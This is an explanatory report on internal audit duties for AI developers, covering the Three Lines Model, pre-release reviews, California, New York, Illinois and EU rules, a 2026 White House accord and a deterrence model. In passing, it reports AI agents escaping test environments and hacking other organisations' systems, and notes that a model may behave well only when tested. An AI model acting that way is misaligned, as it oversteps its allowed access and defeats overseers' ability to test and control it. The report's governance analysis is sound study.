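# Internal audit requirements for AI developers and their effect on safety practice

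## What is an internal audit of an AI developer?

An internal audit is an organisation's examination of its own risks and the controls meant to contain them. Banks, aircraft makers and drug companies have relied on such audits for decades. The practice is new among companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), though some laws and codes of practice now require forms of it. One argument for making it compulsory is that companies required to inspect their systems before release will avoid building what they would not want outsiders to see.

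The effect in question is deterrence, meaning that a developer chooses not to build or release a system, or builds it more safely, because it expects inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) comes close to asserting this when it says that the prospect of independent review may lead developers to invest earlier in stronger safeguards. But the paper is referring to outside auditors, and it cites no study for the point. Inspection by a company's own employees differs because the findings stay inside the company unless a rule requires disclosure, someone leaks them or the company chooses to release them.

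A law that relies on self-inspection is a form of management-based regulation. It requires a firm to plan for and manage its own risks, but does not prescribe the controls or the results. The usual worry about such laws is box-ticking, in which a review meets the formal requirement but cannot change a decision.

### Two practices with one name

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit". Loosely, it means any audit that a company's own staff carry out, including an inspection of a single AI system before launch, for which "pre-release review" is a clearer name. In corporate governance, the term refers more narrowly to a standing team, inside the company or hired by it, that checks whether risk management and controls work across the whole organisation and reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers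 it checks.

An internal audit examines whether an AI developer has a trustworthy process for deciding if a model is safe enough to release. A pre-release review applies that process to one model and ends when the company releases or drops that model. The audit team continues working, and the following year it may examine computer security or check whether managers made the fixes they promised.

Developers often use a model inside the company before any public release, a practice called internal deployment. Brundage and colleagues note that harm can arise even from a model that never reaches a customer. A review tied to the launch date would come too late to prevent such harm, so a sensible pre-release review also precedes wide internal use.

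### The Three Lines Model

The standard account of where auditors sit in a company is the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the field's global professional association. The model divides the work of managing risk into three roles, or lines, beneath the board.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law sets its own threshold for who counts. Its first line consists of the researchers and product teams who build and release the models. They remain responsible for the risk whatever anyone else does. The second line sets and monitors the safety rules. These are usually set out mainly in the safety framework, the developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The second line also includes security and compliance specialists. They advise and challenge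 the first line, but the IIA holds that they are never fully independent of management, because their advice feeds into management's decisions.

The third line is internal audit. It provides assurance, which is a statement, backed by evidence, that controls are adequate and work. Several arrangements protect its independence. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and its budget, and meets the auditors without managers present. The auditors can see whatever people, records and data they need. They make no management decisions, and they don't give assurance on anything they have recently run.

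Internal auditors exert influence by reporting to the board and cannot veto a launch. Blocking a launch is a management decision, and an auditor who made such decisions could no longer judge them independently. A safety team that can block a launch is therefore not doing internal audit, however good its work.

Schuett explains that the board needs to hear from internal audit because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives report to them, and executives may report what they think the board would like to hear. The chief audit executive tells the board how far it can rely on the chief risk officer's account of how large a risk is. Suppose the first line reports that a new model failed every test of whether it could help with biological weapons, and the second line accepts that the model therefore falls below the company's threshold. The auditor has to find out whether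 the tests were rigorous enough to support that conclusion.

AI companies do not always fit the Three Lines Model. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and deployment decisions and oversees the company's safety policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, could not tell whether that officer belonged to the first line or the second. The model allows some blending of those two lines but requires audit to be separate from management. According to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, the revised version that the IIA published in July 2026 among its *Statements of Position* is addressed more directly to boards but keeps the core structure.

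### Evaluations, red teams, impact assessments and external audits

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can find and exploit a flaw in software. An audit assesses something against a standard. It may use evaluations as evidence, or it may assess the evaluations themselves. Schuett lists several ways in which a developer's evaluations can mislead. The developer may never have tested for the capability that matters. Laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary use. The people who built the model often run the tests, and they have reasons to play down a bad result. Most tests also record behaviour without explaining it, so a model that behaved well only when tested would pass.

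In a red-team exercise, people attack a system as a hostile user might, to find out how it fails. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but little can be concluded from a failed one because a more skilled attacker may still succeed. An audit team might commission such an exercise, as Schuett suggests for computer security, and would then ask what the company did about the results.

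An impact assessment predicts how a project will affect people and places, whereas an audit checks what a company has built or done against criteria set beforehand. The oldest relevant kind of impact assessment is the environmental impact assessment (EIA), a required study of a project's likely environmental effects, completed before the project is approved. The algorithmic impact assessment, modelled partly on the EIA, is a compulsory or voluntary study of an algorithmic system's likely effects on people.

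An external audit is performed by a body independent of the developer, with access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues include that access in their definition and would extend it to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. Giving outsiders such access would reduce the internal auditor's main advantage, which is greater access, but not their main weakness, which is sharing an employer with the people under audit.

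The distinction between internal and external audits is less clear than the terms suggest. METR, a research organisation, has tested models for dangerous capabilities on commission from OpenAI and Anthropic. Schuett counts METR as an external auditor, although METR does not consider itself an auditor. Schuett adds that METR would be an internal auditor under a competing definition based on whether the auditor and the company have a contract.

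### One pre-release audit, in five stages

The idea of auditing an AI system internally, from first plan to launch, goes back to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* by Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020). Most of the authors worked at Google. Outside researchers had already exposed serious faults in commercial AI, including face-analysis systems that made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, but such audits tended to come after the product had harmed people. Raji and colleagues proposed that a dedicated team of employees audit each product during development and measure it against the company's own stated principles. They borrowed methods from aerospace, medical devices and finance, and described the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

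| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish the system's purpose, its intended uses and the principles that apply | Ethical review of the use case; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who builds what, interview staff, begin a list of possible failures | Stakeholder map; system map; interview findings; first failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Check that the records of development exist and are complete | Audit checklist; model cards and datasheets from the product team |
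| Testing | Probe the system and rank its risks | Results of adversarial tests; ethical risk analysis chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and plan repairs | Updated failure analysis; remediation plan; design history file; summary report |

In their deliberately low-stakes worked example, a photo-booth company asks a fictional consultancy, Company X, for software that triggers the camera when the customer smiles. At the scoping stage, the product team gives the auditors its requirements and a statement of the principles it intends to follow, and the auditors ask who might be harmed. The harm seems to be limited to a few annoyed customers. At the mapping stage, the auditors start a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the effects of each failure. The analysis shows that failures would most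 affect people who smile differently or less readily, including some autistic people and people from cultures with different habits in front of a camera.

The auditors next gather documentation. A model card records a model's purpose and how well it performs on different groups, and a datasheet describes the data used to train it. Here the datasheet shows that nearly 78% of the training faces belong to people aged 45 or under. If records are missing, the auditors can sometimes make the product team write them after the fact. The auditors then test the detector, largely by trying to make it fail in the ways the earlier analysis predicted, and grade each risk high, middle or low by likelihood and severity. They find that the detector works worse for under-represented groups and that its handling of face data raises a privacy problem.

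At the reflection stage, auditors and engineers plan the fixes together. They might retrain the model on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on, and tell customers what happens to their pictures. Company X could go ahead once it met those conditions.

A second hypothetical client wants a tool to screen families for child abuse. After this audit, the project might instead stall or end, because a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child dead. The auditors present their findings to the product team and the company's leadership. The audit can inform a decision to abandon the system, but leadership makes that decision. Under the five stages, leadership doesn't have to follow the auditors' advice, and the report doesn't have to go to the board as it would under the Three Lines Model.

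Raji and colleagues also leave open which systems should be audited and how large a performance gap between groups a company may accept. They concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and warn that audits can become reputation management. Both clients in the paper are imaginary, so it shows how an audit would run but not whether the prospect of one changes what a company decides to build. The paper does note that a later external auditor could use the audit's trail of documents, which might let outsiders learn something.

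### Schuett's case for a standing audit function

Schuett notes that dangerous capabilities can appear in frontier models without warning, safeguards on a released model can fail, copies can spread, and methods for assessing these risks are immature. A company developing such models should therefore expect some of its safety practices to be defective, and someone should have the job of finding out which.

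An audit function would do that job first of all. Auditors could examine the choice of evaluations, the state of security and the company's adherence to its own safety framework. The last of these matters because several frameworks have contained promises to pause development if safeguards fall short. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have every incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors who attend the meetings and read the documents might notice if compliance had become superficial. (The possible subjects are many, and Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort them into the model, the systems around it and the company's governance.)

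An internal audit function would also keep the board better informed. Schuett gives the cautionary example of OpenAI in November 2023, when directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them, and then lost their own seats after an outcry. Schuett does not claim to know whether an audit function would have changed the outcome. Auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers, though this is a less usual role for them. For example, an engineer whose manager wants to release a model despite signs of danger could go to someone outside the chain of command without sending sensitive information outside the company.

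Schuett acknowledges three limits. First, internal audits slow developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in that work and might have delayed the release by further weeks or months. Second, senior managers can sway auditors informally, even if the auditors are independent on paper, and such delays give managers a motive to do so. Third, the quality of an audit depends on the auditors, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI.

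Schuett judges that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, but wants external auditors alongside the internal ones and expects that regulation will eventually be necessary. Schuett argues largely from good practice in other industries, citing studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. However, well-run firms may simply be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett also tells developers that the first to set up an internal audit function would get most of the publicity, which is probably true but also gives them a reason to set one up for show.

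When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function for these risks. Stelling and colleagues later scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against practices from other high-risk industries. Seven scored zero on internal audit, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for stating that its framework falls under the company's independent internal audit. It was unclear whether those auditors would examine the AI risks themselves or only check that staff had followed procedure. The scores measure published commitments, not practice. Most listed companies have adopted the Three Lines Model, so a zero for a company like Amazon probably means that its safety framework doesn't mention its internal auditors, not that it has none.

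## Which rules oblige AI developers to inspect themselves?

Several laws now require AI developers to examine their own models, but hardly any rule requires an internal audit in the strict sense, where a team checks the company's controls and reports to the board. As of December 2026, California, New York and the European Union (EU) mostly require a safety framework, a risk assessment or a report. Illinois will require annual audits by outsiders from 2028. The EU's Code of Practice and the White House accord of September 2026 come closest to requiring an internal audit, but signing either is voluntary.

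### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a model trained with less is exempt however capable it is. Most of the law's duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

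A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the statute defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve particular dangers, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The framework must also cover safeguards, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors, and the "internal governance practices" that make sure all this happens.

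A company could meet that last item by setting up an internal audit team that reports to the board. The statute would also allow it to use a committee of the managers who run the safety programme.

SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or to use one extensively inside the company. By the time of release, a large developer must also publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. For internal use, it sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The public does not see those summaries. A developer may also black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, provided it explains why and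 keeps the full version for five years.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's law. The companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain some power to check their claims. California hopes to use that evidence to decide whether it needs stricter rules and, if so, which ones.

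The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Violations include a missing report, a false statement about risk, and a failure to follow the company's own framework. A developer that promises internal audits in its framework therefore has a legal duty to carry them out. The developer can withdraw the promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. These rules give a cautious legal department a reason to promise little.

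SB 53 also gives the board a source of information that does not depend on project managers. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risk report dangers anonymously, and must pass those reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. Schuett wanted internal auditors to receive such reports, but SB 53 does not require developers to have internal auditors.

### New York and Illinois

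New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments agreed with the governor, it closely follows California's law. As in California, large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue, must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, although California shortens its limit to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. New York has also set up an office for frontier AI in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), reported in November that registration for developers had opened.

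The amendments also removed something that bears directly on deterrence. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Without that clause, New York's law resembles California's in its main limitation: the developer must assess the risk and tell the authorities about it, but the statute itself sets no level of risk at which the company must stop. Only the company's own framework can do that. (New York City separately requires bias audits of some hiring software, a much narrower local law.)

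Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require such audits. Ziosi counts Illinois, with New York, among the states that took SB 53 as a model, so the audits add to an approach that otherwise relies on the developer's own account.

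California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year. SB 53 became law in the state the following year without that requirement.

Annual audits also aren't timed to model releases. A developer may release several models between audits, so the auditor will often be examining how the company made decisions about a model that is already in use. This can still uncover a weak process, but it doesn't serve as a pre-release review.

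### The EU's self-assessment of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has two separate sets of rules that involve a company assessing its own product. One covers AI systems for sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. The other covers the large general-purpose models that many of these systems run on.

For most of the sensitive uses, which the Act calls high-risk, the provider carries out a "conformity assessment based on internal control". The provider makes three checks:

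1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the system meets the rules on matters such as data, accuracy, human oversight and risk management.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the system, and the way it plans to monitor it once in use, match that documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and electrical goods, and registers the system in an EU database. No outside body has to approve the result, although some biometric systems may need such approval, as may some AI systems built into products that already require outside certification.

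This is the clearest example of a compulsory pre-release review in any of these laws. The provider must finish it before putting the system on the market or into service for its own use, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping the system in-house. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to national authorities on request. The public can generally see the declaration but not the evidence behind it.

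The procedure is still not an internal audit in the strict sense, because it does not require the people who check the system to be independent of those who built it, or to report their findings to the board. A provider may end up with internal auditors anyway, because standards for management systems usually call for them. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, requires internal auditors to be impartial but has them report to the relevant managers.

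Few companies have had to go through the procedure yet. The Act originally applied these rules from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Once the rules apply, national authorities can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

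### The EU's rules for the largest models

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the postponement does not affect them. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can designate other models. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The Act does not mention internal audits of this work.

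The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out in detail how providers can comply with the EU AI Act. Providers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply, and others must do so in another adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter requires a full assessment of systemic risk before a model goes on the market, with lighter tests at set points during development. The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public gets a summary at most. Signatories must also assess their own framework at least once a year while a model is on the market, including recording any failures to follow it and the reasons. This is close to an internal auditor's work, but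 the Code does not require an auditor to do it.

Commitment 8 takes up the question of who should. It asks signatories to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives and operational teams who manage the risk and respond to incidents.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who should not also run research or product development.
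- **Assurance** means telling the board, or another independent body, whether the company's risk assessment and safeguards are adequate. The Code suggests a chief audit executive or a head of internal audit.

This is the Three Lines Model under other names, with assurance as the third line. Under the Code, the person responsible for assurance has the support of "an internal audit function, or equivalent". Signatories must also provide enough staff, money and access to information for these jobs, and must not retaliate against employees who raise concerns.

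Commitment 8 gives signatories good reason to set up an internal audit function, and gives the AI Office a basis for asking about one, but it does not strictly require one. Its list of the parts of a company that may hold these responsibilities includes internal and external assurance providers only "if available". The passage about a head of internal audit describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume to be sufficient, but a company may satisfy the commitment in another way. The phrase "or equivalent" is also open to interpretation. A safety committee might qualify, even if its members helped to write the policies under review.

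### What the Commission can now do

The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model for that purpose, including its source code. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying rules, refusing access, or supplying misleading information.

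Under these powers, a company may have to give a regulator internal records, such as a risk assessment, that it would otherwise keep to itself. The regulator can then compare the assessment with the model.

The first test may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* described Commission questions to both companies about how they contain and test their models.

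It is uncertain whether the Act covers incidents that occur while a model is being tested before release. Some lawyers argue that it does not, because the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The wording of the exemption seems to support them. But the Act also tells providers of the largest models to assess systemic risks that stem from "development", and that word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. If the lawyers are right, a developer could have a legal duty to inspect a model before selling it but no duty to inspect the tests in which the model causes harm.

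### The White House accord

The United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to inspect themselves. Instead, on 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI) signed a two-page document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it on Truth Social as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI. Amazon did not sign, nor did Microsoft, which had the highest score for internal audit in Stelling and colleagues' comparison of safety frameworks.

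The passages quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* set out "four layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
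2. **An internal team.** The company empowers a team to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the board oversees the teams that run the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

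The clause about hacking clearly stems from incidents during testing. Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. The accord's first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it at least addresses the period before release, when these incidents happened.

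On paper, the second and fourth layers together come closer to a strict internal audit than anything in the state laws, because one team checks the controls and an independent board committee hears from the internal auditors. But the accord leaves out most of what protects an auditor's independence under the Three Lines Model. Its four commitments do not give the board committee the power to appoint or dismiss the team's head or to set the team's budget. They do not bar the team from checking controls it helped design. They also leave open whether the team makes repairs itself or only confirms that managers have made them.

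None of the accord's four commitments requires a signatory to publish an audit or send one to the government.

The commitments also carry no penalty for companies that break them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which usually acts when an American company breaks a public promise to its customers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", and according to the document, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

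Outsiders were less impressed by the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026), published by Axios, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In comments to NPR reported by Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord could still gain some legal force if a signatory wrote the four layers into the safety framework that California requires, because the state could then fine the signatory for failing to follow them.

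### The deadlines of December 2026

The accord originally had no dates. After it, the administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The force began by telling companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it met the six signatories and agreed a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out from the White House's statement:

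| Deadline | What each company has undertaken |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house team to monitor the safety of models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

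The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The promise about the board is weaker than the others because, in the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company only "will aim" to have its committee meet.

The order of the deadlines is also odd, since the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist. The reason may be innocent, since auditors need time to learn how a company works and might have useful comments on draft standards. But if they help write the standards, they will be less independent when they apply them.

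A change in the wording of the internal team's job could matter more. In September the job was to check that the controls worked, but in December it became to "monitor model safety", which could mean watching the models themselves. That is normally second-line work, and most frontier developers already have safety staff who do it. A company might therefore meet the December deadline by renaming an existing safety team, without assigning anyone to check that team.

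### Other federal steps

On 3 December 2026, the day of the task force's meeting, the Justice Department issued guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Officials highlighted controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). The guidance does not oblige companies to audit anything, but it gives them an incentive to do so, because prosecutors weigh the quality of a compliance programme when they decide whether to charge a company under investigation and what penalty to seek.

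At least one bill put before Congress would introduce audits. The July 2026 text of *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) provides for licensed outside bodies to assess whether "very large" frontier developers have adequate frameworks, governance, monitoring and responses to detected risks. These audits would again be external, though they would cover the internal arrangements that a developer's own audit team ought to check. In September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse over AI legislation.

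### The rules compared

The table separates the EU's binding duties on large models from Commitment 8. A dash means the table gives no detail, though the law may still have a provision.

| Rule | Covers | What the developer must examine or arrange | Before release or internal use? | Who sees the result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risk, under its own published framework | Framework must cover review before release and extensive internal use | Public sees a summary at release; a state office receives summaries on internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
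| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Much as in California | Much as in California | Public sees the framework; a state office receives incident reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Audit follows the calendar, not releases | — | — |
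| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of AI for listed sensitive uses and in regulated products | The system, its documentation and the quality management system | Yes, before sale and before the provider's own use | National authorities on request; public generally sees the declaration | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Systemic risks, security and serious incidents | Under the Code, full assessment before release; duties during internal testing are in dispute | AI Office; public sees a summary at most | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
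| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | Providers that sign the safety chapter | Who oversees, manages, monitors and gives assurance on systemic risk | Continuous | Board or another independent body | None for declining to sign; the Act's fines still apply |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Controls, checked by an internal team and an external auditor | Controls apply during training and deployment; no review tied to release | Independent board committee | None |

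## Why might a duty to inspect deter unsafe systems, and why might it fail?

Most of these rules require developers to inspect their systems but let them decide what to build. Whether the duty to inspect changes what they build depends largely on what they expect to happen after an inspection.

### Four ways an inspection can matter

The simplest effect of an inspection is to inform managers. They may not know that a new model can get past a bank's defences, or that its safeguards fail in languages nobody tested. Once they know, they may fix the problem because they never wanted it. The fix makes the system safer, but this is not deterrence, because the managers are responding to the inspectors' findings rather than to the prospect of an inspection.

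Inspections also create records that a regulator can demand, a plaintiff can obtain for a lawsuit, or an employee can give to a journalist. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004), a study of environmental self-audits by American companies, mentions disgruntled employees, subpoenas and "unmarked brown envelopes" that reach the Environmental Protection Agency. A company that expects outsiders to see its findings has a reason to avoid designs that would look bad in the records.

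Some evidence from Mexican petrol stations suggests that the prospect of exposure changes behaviour, although government inspectors did the checking there. Many stations gave customers less petrol than they paid for, and in Mexico City the fines were only 37% of what stations gained by cheating. In August 2006 the consumer protection agency began publishing every station's inspection record online. Guerrero (2011), in *Essays in Regulatory Economics*, estimates that the website cut the probability of a violation by 20%. Local newspapers then printed lists of offenders, and a named station lost a little over 2% of its sales that month. Stations with bad records improved about as much whether or not the newspapers named them, which suggests that owners were reacting to the threat of publicity.

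An inspection can also deter unsafe systems if someone can delay or refuse a release because of what it finds. A project leader who knows a reviewer can hold up a launch for three months will try not to give the reviewer a reason to, even if no outsider would ever hear about the delay. Internal auditors in the strict sense cannot block a launch, so this power has to belong to whoever runs the pre-release review, or to the executives or board who act on its findings.

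Finally, a duty to inspect may raise the standing of safety staff long before release. Engineers who will have to satisfy a reviewer have a reason to ask the safety team's opinion while changes are still easy to make. Supporters of environmental impact assessment hoped for a similar effect. At an AI developer, the safety team might argue for leaving some data out of training, or against giving an agent access to the internet. Outsiders would find this influence very hard to measure, because there is no record of designs that nobody proposed.

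Records, the power to hold a release and early influence all work by anticipation, so only they count as deterrence in the strict sense.

### A worked example

Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison between a gain and an expected penalty. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, assume that people commit a harmful act when its benefit to them is at least as large as the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. With self-inspection, that chance has two parts, because someone inside the company must find the flaw and someone outside must learn of it. The developer therefore chooses the safer design when

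G < p × q × L

Here G is the extra profit from the risky design, p is the chance that the inspection finds the flaw, and q is the chance that the finding reaches an outsider who can act on it. L is the loss that follows, whether from fines, lawsuits, lost customers or an order to withdraw the product.

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $40 million by releasing an agent with few limits on what it does on a customer's computer. These figures are fictional, except the $1 million fine in the last row, which is the maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53. For simplicity, assume that no outsider would discover the flaw without the inspection.

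| Case | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance the finding gets out | Loss if it does | Expected loss | Design chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0% | — | $200 million | $0 | Risky |
| Thorough inspection, findings get out | 60% | 50% | $200 million | $60 million | Safer |
| Thorough inspection, findings stay secret | 60% | 5% | $200 million | $6 million | Risky |
| Superficial inspection | 30% | 50% | $200 million | $30 million | Risky |
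| Thorough inspection, fine is the only loss | 60% | 50% | $1 million | $0.3 million | Risky |

If an inspection is thorough and its findings may well get out, the developer expects to lose $60 million by taking the risk, so it builds the safer version. The expected loss falls to $6 million if the findings will almost certainly stay secret, and the duty then no longer deters the developer. The duty changes this developer's decision only if the chance of a finding getting out is above one in three.

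Managers learn from an inspection even if its results stay secret. If it uncovers a bug that would cost the company $5 million to repair or $15 million in lost customers if left alone, they will repair it whether or not anyone else finds out. But they have no such financial reason to repair a flaw that harms only strangers.

California's fine alone would have almost no effect on this developer, so the rest of the loss would have to come from courts, customers or other regulators. The European Union's ceiling is much higher. At 3% of turnover, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million. Arlen (2022) argues in *Battle for our Souls* that the law can't deter misconduct by organisations unless sanctions remove the profit they expect from it. However, no penalty can take more than a company owns, so even a severe one may be smaller than the harm from a catastrophe.

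A reviewer who can delay a release can deter an unsafe design even if the finding stays secret, because the delay loses the company money. Suppose the inspection has a 60% chance of finding the flaw, the reviewer would delay the launch in 80% of the cases where it does, and a delay would cost $100 million. The expected loss is then 60% × 80% × $100 million, or $48 million, which is enough to make the developer choose the safer design. This deterrent depends on the reviewer being willing to delay the launch, which is harder when the reviewer works for the company that would lose the money.

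The example treats a company as one person weighing expected gains against losses. In practice, a manager may earn a bonus for a fast launch and leave before any lawsuit, so the company's loss may not weigh much in the decision. Other managers would reject a dangerous design however profitable it was. The calculation is most useful for showing which quantities a law has to change. One of them, the chance of finding the flaw, is largely under the company's control.

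### When it pays not to know

A developer can escape deterrence by inspecting only superficially, and it has a reason to do so whenever others can use its findings against it.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, studied this problem in companies that police their employees. American law can make a company criminally liable for what its staff, even menial workers, do on its behalf (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997). A company that monitors its staff discourages some offences but also uncovers others, for which it may then be penalized. If those penalties are large enough, raising them further can lead the company to monitor less, and crime may increase. Arlen proposed making the company's fine depend on how much effort it put into monitoring.

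A company that investigates itself can be fined for what it finds. During a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, Coors discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal emissions of ethanol. It disclosed the review, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, point out that the regulator would never have known of the violations without the company's investigation.

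Their article uses a mathematical model to explain why ordinary penalties lead firms to investigate too little. In the model, a firm must pay for an investigation to learn what harm it is causing, and then decides whether to repair the fault. The regulator might discover the fault whether or not the firm investigates, but an investigation makes discovery more likely because it leaves documents and witnesses.

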